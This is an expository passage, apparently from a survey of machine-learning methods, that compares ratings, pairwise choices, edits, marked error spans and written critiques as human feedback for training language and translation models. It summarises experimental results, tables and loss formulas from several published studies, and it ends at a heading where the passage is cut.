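Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and pairwise choices give the same preferences. They used answers from Alpaca, an early open chatbot model with seven billion parameters. People scored single answers from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into choices by treating the answer with the higher score as the winner and equal scores as a tie. They did the same with feedback from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The table groups the results by type of match.

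| Result for the same pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and pairwise choices disagreed on 59% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of those that GPT-3.5 judged. (The paper's running text swaps these two figures.) Of the pairs that people judged, about 45% were tied in only one format, and 14% had opposite winners in the two formats. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

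Ties were common in the ratings partly because people mostly used the upper part of the scale. About 80% of answers scored above 4, and many got the maximum of 7. Two answers that each deserve about a 6 will often get the same rating, even if a reader who saw them together would prefer one.

Ratings and pairwise choices still agree poorly. The human labels matched on 41% of pairs, while unrelated labels would match on 33%, given how often each result occurred. But people who used the same format hardly agreed more. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Counted the same way, ratings and choices agree on 63% of pairs. Much of the apparent conflict between formats may therefore be ordinary noise in judging two similar answers. Consistent with this, the pairs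 with conflicting results were closer in perceived quality, and the people comparing them disagreed more.

Some reversals seem to occur because people use different criteria when rating than when comparing. In one case, comparers picked a dense answer because the other was dull, while raters marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract mentions an opposite case, in which raters scored the denser answer higher but comparers chose the other for its accuracy. These examples don't show a general pattern.

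Wang and colleagues found a much closer match. The difference between two replies' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But their annotators had just scored both replies when they chose between them, so a contradiction would have been obvious. Averaging over several people also removed some noise.

Comparisons still added information. Annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A developer with only the ratings would treat all of these pairs as ties.

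### What models learned from each format

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the standardised ratings, averaged over people, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to train another on the comparisons. Feedback on 800 translations is very little for a neural network, so about 80% of training batches came from 90,000 other translations that a program had scored. The researchers then tested how closely each reward model's ranking of 1,314 new translations matched a ranking by the number of edits needed to turn each one into a human reference translation. Finally, they used each reward model to train the translation system by reinforcement learning.

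| Feedback | Correlation with reference-based quality | BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.0 |
| Human ratings | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Human ratings, self-consistent people only | 0.23 | 28.1 |
| Human comparisons | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Simulated ratings | 0.26 | 28.2 |
| Simulated comparisons | 0.13 | 27.8 |

The system learned more from ratings than from pairwise choices, but the advantage was only 0.3 BLEU points. Training directly on the ratings, without a reward model, reached just 27.5 BLEU. Selecting self-consistent raters nearly doubled the agreement between people but did not improve the translations, probably because averaging over 16 people had already removed most of the noise.

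Human error doesn't seem to explain the gap, because comparisons also did worse in the simulated rows, where a program derived both kinds of feedback from the same automatic quality score. However, the program put scores between 0 and 1 directly into the Bradley–Terry formula, which made the simulated comparisons a weak signal, as in Ji and colleagues' model. If the program labelled the additional training pairs in the same way, this weakness also limited the model trained on human comparisons.

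Wang and colleagues trained much larger reward models, based on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They also tested two ways to use the strength of a preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

margin loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

weighted loss = −m log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose annotators call draft B much better than draft A, and the reward model already scores B one point higher. The plain loss is 0.31, the weighted loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss penalizes this correct ranking as heavily as a serious mistake because the gap is less than three points. The weighted loss gives a strong preference as much influence as three slight ones.

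The test was RewardBench, a set of almost 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. A reward model is right when it scores the better reply higher.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with weighted loss | 93.7% |
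| Ratings first, then the same ratings converted into pairs | 92.9% |
| Comparisons with weighted loss first, then ratings | 92.2% |

Ratings and weighted comparisons did equally well, given that the standard error of these figures is about half a percentage point. Ratings beat plain comparisons by more, but part of that lead may be luck, because the team reported whichever saved version of each model scored best on this benchmark. Cleaning the data mattered about as much as the format. The best model's score fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when the researchers kept the pairs with wide disagreement, and to 92.3% when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar.

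The gain from combining the formats fits the finding that people often prefer one of two replies with equal scores. Ratings converted into pairs can't supply those preferences, and adding the converted pairs brought no improvement. The converted pairs also worked badly for DPO. On AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, a chat model won 38.1% of contests before DPO, 40.4% after training on real comparisons and 32.6% after training on converted ratings. On Arena Hard, which has more difficult prompts, the figures were 55.7%, 52.8% and 47.7%, so neither kind of pair helped.

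Developers still convert ratings into pairwise preferences. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers paired ratings of research hypotheses only when the same scientist had given both, so that a strict scientist's scores were never compared with a generous one's. The best reward model predicted the preferred hypothesis in about 61% of test pairs. The scientists never chose between hypotheses directly, so the result doesn't show whether direct choices would have worked better.

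Whitfill and Slocum provide further evidence that strength of preference is worth recording. Models trained on how much annotators would pay for the better reply also scored higher on preference benchmarks.

The two kinds of reward model suit different uses even when they are equally accurate, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores. Scores from the model trained on ratings mostly stayed within the 0–4 range of its training data, so a developer could discard every reply that scored below 3. On the benchmark, the best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a reply that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

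### Models judged in their own format

Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each format and examined whether the format of the final test affects which model looks better. They had too little human data for training, so all the training feedback came from GPT-3.5, and people only judged the results.

GPT-3.5 supplied 24,600 ratings for $150 and 46,500 comparisons for $600, because it judged each pair in both orders. It called almost half of the pairs equal, and the researchers dropped those. Both reward models therefore learned from about 25,000 labels, but the comparisons cost four times as much. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts, and judges compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model.

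When people judged by choosing between two answers, a randomly picked Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by the model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the model trained on comparisons won 45.1%, gains of 5.3 and 11.2 points over random picks. When people scored each answer separately and the higher score won, the gains were 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 points for the one trained on comparisons. In each format, the model trained on that kind of feedback did better, and the pattern was similar with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

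The experiment gives some evidence that judges who compare responses favor a model trained on comparisons, but hardly any that judges who rate responses favor a model trained on ratings. A win rate on 553 prompts has a standard error of about two percentage points. The lead of 5.9 points among people who compared is about twice the standard error of the difference, while the lead of 0.7 points among people who rated could easily be chance. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs before training, so the loss function is probably not the cause.

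A developer who trains and tests with comparisons could thus report an 11-point gain that shrinks to 4 points when people score the same answers one at a time. The other two experiments are less open to this problem. One used BLEU, which relies on human reference translations rather than ratings or comparisons. The other used RewardBench, which consists of pairs and so should favour training on comparisons, but the model trained on ratings did just as well.

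### Ratings and comparisons by AI judges

The formats differ more clearly when language models do the judging, as developers increasingly have them do. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. Each judge first picked the better of two chatbot replies. Another model then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors unchanged. The rewritten reply won about 35% of direct comparisons, but it overtook the other reply in only about 9% of cases when the judge scored the two separately from 1 to 7. The figures varied little with the style of the rewrite, and the largest judges were no more resistant than the smallest.

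Part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted changes. The rewritten reply had to win outright, so moving from a lower score than the other reply to a tie didn't count. A format that produces many ties will look stable by this measure.

Another test used pairs of replies that should have tied. The prompts contained formatting rules that a program could check, such as "exactly three paragraphs", and both replies followed all of them. The judges had instructions to consider only these rules, and they could declare a tie. When they scored each reply separately, they gave equal scores to 85–93% of pairs. When they compared the replies directly, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases and tended to prefer the more assertive or elaborate reply.

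A useless judge that gives everything the same score would pass this test, so Tripathi and colleagues also paired a reply that followed every rule with one that broke some of them. Judges identified the better reply in both formats when the styles were alike. When the faulty reply sounded assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that reply broke only one or two rules, but separate scores stayed about as accurate.

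This matters for public chatbot rankings, many of which rely on direct comparisons. The researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the ranking. These models rose considerably when the judge compared answers and less when it scored them. Comparisons by AI judges can also form cycles, like the one among the brief, friendly and detailed replies. Llama 3 models produced such cycles in 8–11% of the cases examined.

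None of this shows that people react the same way. The judges were 2024 models, and the main criterion was whether a reply followed instructions. Wang and colleagues offer an indirect comparison. They required annotators to explain their choices in writing, and a language model classified only 6% of the explanations as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or an authoritative tone. The share may be low partly because the guidelines told annotators to put instructions and correctness first. But a confident tone can also sway people without their noticing, and neither team tested people with rewritten replies.

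### Why the results differ

The experiments used outputs that differed to varying degrees. If one refund reply contains a false promise and the other doesn't, both formats will usually identify the better one. If both replies are correct and one is a little warmer, each may get a 4, while a direct comparison reveals the difference in tone. That difference is useful if the shop cares about warmth, but if it cares only about whether the deadline is right, choosing between the replies adds noise and a tie is the better answer. How a form handles ties therefore matters most for close pairs. Wang and colleagues allowed no ties and then removed pairs without a clear average preference, while Bansal and colleagues counted every tie that appeared in only one format as a disagreement.

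The task also affects how much a single score can express. A bilingual reader can score a translation by checking it against the original sentence. Deciding whether a poem in Shakespeare's style deserves a 5 out of 7 is harder, but a reader may still know at once which of two poems is better.

Ratings did well in the experiments that reduced differences between raters. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each person's scores and averaged them over many people, and Wang and colleagues removed outliers before averaging. A product that gets one score from each of 10,000 users can't standardise each user's scores, so these results provide little evidence about how well its ratings would work.

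The size of the model is another possible reason. The translation reward model was small and was trained on human comparisons of only 400 pairs, so it had to learn almost from scratch what a good translation looks like. A model with 70 billion parameters has already learned a lot about what makes a good reply, and a few thousand comparisons may be enough to adjust it. But the experiments also differ in task, date and amount of data, and none varied model size alone.

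What a comparison teaches also depends on how the developer chose the pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse a common method in which a model writes N drafts, a judge marks the best, and the developer pairs it with another draft. In the simplest case, the rejected draft comes from a separate random draw and the judge never errs. If a share F of the model's drafts are no better than a given draft, and no single draft is common, Bradley–Terry training gives that draft a reward of about

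(N − 1) log F + a constant for the prompt

If one draft is better than 90% of the others and another is better than 50%, their rewards differ by log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 with N = 2, and the trained model predicts that people prefer the better draft 64% of the time. With N = 8, the difference is seven times as large and the prediction is 98%. People's opinions of the two drafts are the same in both cases, so the strength of preference that the model learns depends partly on how the feedback was collected.

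A large N makes each comparison more decisive, but the model learns little about how mediocre drafts compare with bad ones. When a developer pairs two random drafts, both come from the worse half 25% of the time, but the best of eight drafts comes from the worse half only 0.4% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when judgments are scarce and a small one when generating drafts is the main cost. In the experiments with people, the translation pairs had the widest quality gaps the researchers could find, whereas the Alpaca pairs were samples from a single model. Ratings don't depend in this way on how outputs are paired.

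Finally, two datasets in the same format can differ more in their results than two formats do. Banerjee and colleagues trained chat models on human comparisons. Models trained on HelpSteer3, a successor to Wang and colleagues' dataset, improved steadily as the budget grew, but those trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset ended up worse than the untrained models. In HelpSteer3, annotators with written guidelines chose between assistant replies. The Stanford dataset consists of pairs of Reddit comments on the same post, where the later comment counts as better if it earned a higher score. Jokes and visibility also raise these scores, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Restricting the topics and filtering by score didn't close the gap.

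## Experiments comparing edits, marked errors and pairwise choices

Marked spans and edits show which words are at fault, while a rating or a choice covers the whole output. A model should therefore learn more from each output that people mark or edit, if they can do so consistently and without taking too long.

### Effort and agreement

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared edits and error marks as feedback on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Eight of the ten participants were students of translation or interpreting. Each person edited 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and then chose between the two methods for each of a final 100.

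| | Edits | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, same person, second time | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, between people | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Sentences left unchanged or unmarked | 0.3% | 26% |

Editing a sentence took about five times as long as marking the errors in one. Everyone edited first and marked afterwards, so practice may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

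People agreed more about edits than about marks. The alphas measure agreement only on the share of words each person changed or marked in a sentence. If two people each mark one word in a ten-word sentence, they agree perfectly on this measure, even if they picked different words.

Clear instructions and professional experience may make marks more consistent. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) hired three professional translators and told them to mark only words they would change or delete. On 43 sentences from software documentation, their agreement (alpha) was 0.31 for the share of words marked and 0.47 for the individual words.

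When participants in the TED study could choose, they marked 62% of sentences and edited the rest. The policy they described most often was to edit sentences that needed new words or a different order, and to mark wrong words, which took less effort than looking up replacements. Yet 60% said afterwards that they generally preferred editing.

### Over-editing

The participants edited all but three of the sentences they were given to edit, but marked no errors in 273 of those they were given to mark. The drafts in the two sets were of similar quality, so people must have edited many sentences in which they would have marked nothing. They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked.

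In one case, the system translated "It was a thick forest" with the wrong German word for "thick". The editor corrected that word but also replaced "Es war" ("it was") with "Es handelte sich um", a longer phrase that means the same here. A developer who treats every changed word as an error would teach the model that "Es war" was wrong.

The gap between the two formats somewhat overstates over-editing, because some of the extra changes added missing words or corrected word order, and participants could not mark either kind of error.

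### What each format leaves out

Errors in a draft can survive into the edited version. Kreutzer and colleagues found cases of this by inspecting examples, but didn't measure how common such errors are. In one sentence, the translation system had turned the name of a program, "cadnano", into "Caboano", and the editor left it. In another, a speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the present-day ocean. The system took "today" to mean when the speaker was looking, and the editor changed it to "daily", which kept the misreading. Such errors don't make a sentence less fluent, so editors tend to miss them when something else more obviously needs repair.

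SFT on the edited text would teach the model that "Caboano" is correct. DPO would do less harm because the name appears in both the preferred and the rejected text, but it would provide hardly any signal to correct the name.

Marking errors doesn't work well for omissions, because the missing words aren't there to click on. One translation, for example, left out the word "ordinarily". Draft A in the refund example has the same problem, since it never tells the customer to return the kettle.

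Developers can partly work around this. The professional translators in the software study had instructions to mark misplaced words as wrong, which flags the word but doesn't show where it belongs. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), people evaluating answers to factual questions marked sentences in the source documents that contained information missing from the answer. An employee could similarly highlight the rule about returns in the shop's refund policy.

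### From marks to token-level rewards

A language model chooses one token at a time, so training can raise or lower the probability of each token separately. Kreutzer and colleagues gave every unmarked token a reward of 0.5 and every marked token a reward of −0.5, and then maximised

sum over all tokens of δₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here δₜ is the reward for token yₜ, and p is the probability the model assigns to yₜ given the source text x and the tokens before yₜ. If an employee marks "within two days" in draft A, training makes those words less likely and the apology more likely.

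The researchers fine-tuned a general translation model on about 1,000 sentences in each format. They compared its output with reference translations using BLEU, METEOR (which also counts matches between related words) and TER, which counts the changes needed to turn a translation into the reference.

| Training data | BLEU (higher is better) | METEOR (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
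| None | 23.9 | 42.7 | 58.6 |
| All edits | 24.6 | 44.7 | 57.4 |
| One-fifth of the edits | 24.1 | 44.2 | 57.9 |
| Marks, −0.5 and 0.5 | 24.6 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Marks, 0 and 1 | 24.4 | 44.0 | 57.5 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from edits | 24.6 | 44.7 | 57.4 |
| One weight per sentence, from marks | 24.5 | 43.8 | 57.6 |

With the same number of sentences, training on edits gave better results than training on marks only on METEOR. Collecting one-fifth of the edits took about as long as collecting all the marks. Compared with that fifth, the full set of marks did better on BLEU and TER and equally well on METEOR. Three bilingual raters also compared new translations with those of the original model. They judged 49% better and 35% worse after training on edits, and 43% better and 36% worse after training on marks. With 120 translations per format, the difference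 between edits and marks could be due to chance.

The positions of the marks explain only part of the improvement. Random marks produced 0.2 of the 0.7-point gain in BLEU and about half of the gain in METEOR. A single weight for each sentence, calculated from the edits, worked as well as the edited texts. This suggests neither the positions nor the new words mattered much, but it is unclear from the published formula whether better or worse sentences received more weight.

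### Better use of marked spans

A penalty on every marked token is crude, because some words in a faulty span may be fine. The correct reply to the kettle customer also contains "within" and "days". Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, therefore penalize the span as a whole:

loss for a marked span = −w log(1 − p(span))

The probability of the span, p(span), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and w is larger for serious errors. If the model gives "within" a probability of 0.8, "two" 0.5 and "days" 0.9, the span's probability is 0.36, and with w = 1 the loss is 0.45. Lowering only the probability of "two" to 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.04, so training can leave the probabilities of the other words almost unchanged. The loss is close to zero once the span is unlikely, whereas with a fixed negative reward, such as −0.5, training can keep lowering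 the loss by pushing the span's probability towards zero.

The method also ignores everything after the first error. That text follows a mistake the trained model should no longer make, so it may be a poor example of how to continue a correct text.

Zhang and colleagues trained two translation models of about 600 million parameters, each on roughly 30,000 translations in which professional translators had marked errors and their severity. The figures below are scores from MetricX, an automatic measure of translation errors, so lower scores are better.

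| Training method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| SFT on whole translations | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| DPO, fewer or milder errors preferred | 3.79 | 4.07 |
| SFT on unmarked tokens only | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| The same, with a penalty for marked spans | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| The same, ignoring text after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

Zhang and colleagues made the pairs for DPO from the same marks, added up into one score per translation, so token-level and whole-output training used the same human feedback. Token-level training was clearly better for German. For Chinese, the two were equal on MetricX, but DPO did much worse on COMET, another automatic measure.

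Most of the advantage over ordinary SFT on German came from ignoring text after the first error, which made no difference on Chinese. SFT, a simpler method, came close on German when the researchers added human reference translations and removed every translation with an error. It scored 2.95, compared with 2.88 for the full method with the same references. Nobody judged the final translations by hand, and MetricX was trained on the same professional marks, so it may favour models trained on them.

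### Marks and choices in the same amount of time

For long answers, marking errors may take no longer than choosing between outputs. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the same group of workers either marked errors in one answer to a question or compared four answers in all six possible pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question. The marks distinguished irrelevant or repetitive passages, factual errors and missing information, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on each type.

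Reinforcement learning then used either these three reward models or one trained on the choices. In 200 test cases, people preferred the answer from the model trained on marks in 61, preferred the answer from the model trained on choices in 49 and saw no difference in 90. The gap between 61 and 49 could easily be chance. The difference in completeness was clearer, with 39 wins to 19 for the model trained on marks. Training on choices reduced factual errors but made irrelevance and repetition worse than before training.

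Separate reward models also let a developer see and adjust such trade-offs. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 tokens because the model copied large parts of its sources. Without the reward for factual accuracy, it answered more directly but invented facts.

### Marked passages that a model rewrites

People can also mark faults and leave the rewriting to a model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected feedback on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to demanding questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, gave a reason for each and chose the better of two answers. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for a choice alone,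 because choosing already required careful reading of two long answers. Highlighting would probably add proportionally more time with two short refund replies.

The Llama model then repaired the disliked passages one at a time, guided by the reasons. An answer with four disliked passages produces five versions, including the original, and four preference pairs. The later version in each pair counts as better. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 pairs.

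The researchers trained the model on different selections of these pairs and had people compare the answers it gave for 40 new prompts. A language model also judged answers to 138 prompts.

| Training | Preference pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from best, 95% interval | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on final rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
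| Plain choices | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| SFT, then original against first repair | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| SFT, then original against final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| SFT, then a sample of stepwise repairs | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| SFT, then all stepwise repairs | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The lead of 169 points over plain choices corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, but the interval runs from 51% to 81%. The interval is wide because people made only 263 comparisons among seven models. The AI judge gave a more precise estimate and a larger lead, though it may share some of the rewriting model's preferences.

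The larger number of pairs doesn't explain the lead. When stepwise repairs were reduced to 277 pairs, their human-judged Elo fell by only 14 points and remained 155 points above that of plain choices. The selection of repairs seems to matter instead. Pairs that covered only the first disliked passage scored 95 points lower than an equally large sample from all stages of repair, although each pair in both sets shows a single repair. The uncertainty intervals on the human-judged scores don't confirm this difference, but it was larger under the AI judge.

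The comparison with plain choices isn't entirely fair, because the model trained on them was the only one without prior SFT on the rewritten answers. SFT alone didn't improve the model, so its absence probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it may have made preference training more effective for the other models. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test plain choices after SFT, which would have settled the question.

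They also didn't test rewrites made without human feedback, so the Llama model might have improved its answers just as much if told to revise them without the annotators' highlights. Training on the stepwise pairs with ordinary DPO could make the model's output collapse, so the researchers used a variant designed for pairs of very similar texts.

### Translators' edits as preference pairs

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly how SFT affects later preference training. Translation companies usually publish the edited text and discard the draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues kept both and treated the edit as preferred. They trained a multilingual language model on 7,000 English-to-German and 9,290 English-to-Russian examples.

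Preference training uses a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts instead of an ever larger one. A combined loss adds the SFT loss to this preference loss. The figures are scores from XCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality, used here without reference translations.

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| SFT on edits | 95.63 | 95.29 |
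| Preferences only | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| Combined loss | 95.67 | 95.55 |
| SFT, then preferences | 95.87 | 95.62 |
| SFT, then combined loss | 95.91 | 95.85 |

Preference training alone did not teach the model to translate reliably into Russian. Before training, the model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and learning to prefer an edit over a draft doesn't make either one a likely output. SFT fixed this, and preference training then added a small gain. Combining SFT and preference training also worked best on summaries in the experiments with simulated editors that tested the theorems on imitation and preference learning.

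SFT on the edited text also made the faulty draft more likely, because the two share most of their words. This side effect explains why the rejected draft is useful. For Russian, the draft's probability rose more than the edit's. The model gave the edit a higher probability than the draft in 59% of test pairs before SFT, 57% after SFT, and 68% after SFT followed by the combined loss.

Berger, Exel and colleagues call the preference for an edited translation over its draft reliable by construction, since the editor meant to improve the draft. But some edits are matters of taste, which weakens that claim. The experiment included no ordinary choices between two translations, and no people judged the results. The best models scored higher than the translators' own edits, which scored 95.55 for German and 95.29 for Russian, so the measure may miss some of what the translators were paid to fix.

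A developer can also use where in a response the edits were made. *RLHF-V* (2023) does this for models that respond to images, using a variant of DPO that gives the segments people corrected more weight than the unchanged ones. It reports that this makes better use of corrections of false statements.

### Reward models from professional writers' edits

Experienced writers agree on some common faults in prose, even though literary quality is harder to define than correctness in translation. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had professional writers edit AI-generated paragraphs and grouped the faults into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary explanation.

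The resulting collection contains 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, with a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. They tested the models on 4,729 judgments from five datasets about which of two texts was better written.

| Model | Average accuracy over five datasets |
|---|---|
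| Trained on pairs and scores | 74.3% |
| Trained on scores only | 73.4% |
| Trained on pairs only | 67.7% |
| AI-text detector | 65.0% |
| OpenAI's o3, without training for the task | 64.3% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 60.5% |

The average overstates how well the trained models judge writing because one dataset pairs human writing with AI imitations. The AI-text detector, which had no training in literary quality, got every pair in that dataset right. A model trained on human edits of AI text can also learn to recognise human wording. Without this dataset, the averages would be about 68% for the best trained model, 63% for o3 and 53% for Skywork. When both texts were written by humans, the best trained model was right 67% of the time, about the same as o3. The trained model predicted the choices of ordinary chatbot users only 51% of the time, so the qualities professionals improve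 may differ from those users choose.

The study can't show that models learn more from edits than from pairwise choices, because nobody made pairwise choices between the same paragraphs. Skywork was trained on different texts, with feedback from different people. Training on scores alone also worked almost as well as training on pairs and scores together, although half of those scores were for edited texts.

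A test with nine professional writers gives better evidence that the reward model is useful. A language model trained on the edits produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and the researchers dropped revisions that the reward model scored below the draft. The writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring one. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% when its scores differed by more than a point.

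When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied a writer's edits to a draft one at a time, the reward model's median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. They had trained the model only on complete original drafts and complete edited versions, so it had learned something about the individual changes even though the training data didn't mark them.

### Locating the fault or supplying the correction

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues measures the effect of where feedback is applied. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to avoid toxic language, using scores from an automatic detector. One version received a single score at the end of each text, while the other received a score after each sentence, equal to the change in toxicity that the sentence caused. Both sets of rewards add up to the same total, apart from a constant, so they differ only in where they apply. The average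 toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.19 to 0.13 with a single score and to 0.08 with sentence-level scores. Location alone can therefore make training more effective, at least when a program supplies it consistently.

Together with the German translation results, this is the best evidence that locating faults helps. In both cases, the signals about the whole output and about its parts came from the same source. The advantage of rewritten passages over plain choices is less clear evidence, because the annotators also gave reasons and the model supplied new text.

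How much a human mark helps a model correct an error depends on what the model can find by itself. Berger, Riezler and colleagues asked two models to correct translations, with and without professionals' marks. Llama 13B changed only 7% of the faulty words without the marks and 15% with them. Among the 100 sentences with the most such changes, the share with correct repairs rose from 32% to 67%. GPT-3.5 changed 77% of the faulty words without marks and 78% with them, though the marks reduced its changes to other words from 16% to 14%. Current models are far more capable than either, so marking a clumsy phrase may now add little. Marking "within two days" as wrong can still help if the model has no access to the shop's payment times.

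In that case, however, the mark doesn't include the right deadline, so the model might replace two days with five, whereas the edit supplies "ten working days". Supplying the correction should help most with facts, names and requirements that the model wouldn't otherwise produce, and with omissions, which nobody can highlight in the draft. None of these experiments tested such cases separately. The largest measured gain from supplied text, on Russian translation, came mainly from training the model to translate the text instead of its instructions. Any good translations could have trained it to do this.

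Human-written corrections seem to matter less for faults that the model knows how to repair. The TED translation model learned almost as well from marked errors as from edits, and marking took a fifth of the effort. The Llama model could write its own repairs once people had shown it what they disliked. A shop could therefore ask employees to mark faults in tone and edit only wrong or missing facts.

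## Experiments with written critiques

In a written critique, a person can explain why a passage is wrong or point out something missing from the draft, which they couldn't do by highlighting text. Unlike an edit, a critique leaves the new wording to someone else, in most experiments a language model. It can therefore be hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the critique and how much from the model.

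### Three routes from a critique to a better model

In the refund example, the employee's critique of draft A was "Friendly, but we can't pay in two days, and she has to send the kettle back first". A developer can use this sentence in three ways.

The first is to train the reply-writing model on a version of draft A that a model has revised to follow the critique.

The second is to train a model to write critiques. The model is given the customer's message and draft A, and learns to imitate the employee's sentence. The trained critic can comment on thousands of drafts that no employee has read. People can use its comments when they rate drafts, or another model can use them to revise the drafts. *Text2Grad* (2025) describes a reward model that writes a critique and labels stretches of the output as positive or negative. Training can use these labels the same way as marked spans.

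The third method uses a generative reward model, which writes a comparison of two drafts before it picks one. A developer who trains it only on people's choices rewards it for picking draft B, even if its stated reason is that draft A has too many exclamation marks. With the employee's critique, the developer can add reward when the comparison also mentions the false deadline and the missing return. The developer then uses the reward model to train the reply-writing model in the usual way.

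### Early experiments with summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on human critiques of summaries, then asked labelers to list every fault they could find in new summaries. Some labelers worked alone, while others also received up to eight machine-written critiques. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, labelers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers, so labelers weren't simply accepting every machine-written critique.

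Labelers also gave ordinary model-written summaries lower ratings when they had the critiques, an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 when they worked alone. So a rating can be high partly because the rater missed faults, although most of the additional faults that labelers found with the critiques were minor.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote 20 revisions for each critique, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revision that most closely matched each critique. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions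 57% of the time, but with 100 test posts the standard error was five percentage points.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,000 training posts and paid annotators. For each post, one annotator chose between two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. Training on the revisions worked at least as well as training on the ideal summaries.

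The 2023 experiment also compared critiques with preference-based training. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices picked the best of 64 summaries. When a model trained on revisions wrote those summaries, people preferred the one picked to the human-written summary about 50.8% of the time. This combination did better than critiques or choices alone, but it used more human feedback than either. The result is more impressive than the 51% from 2022, because people preferred the new human-written summaries to the ones by the Reddit authors 72% of the time.

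### HelpSteer3

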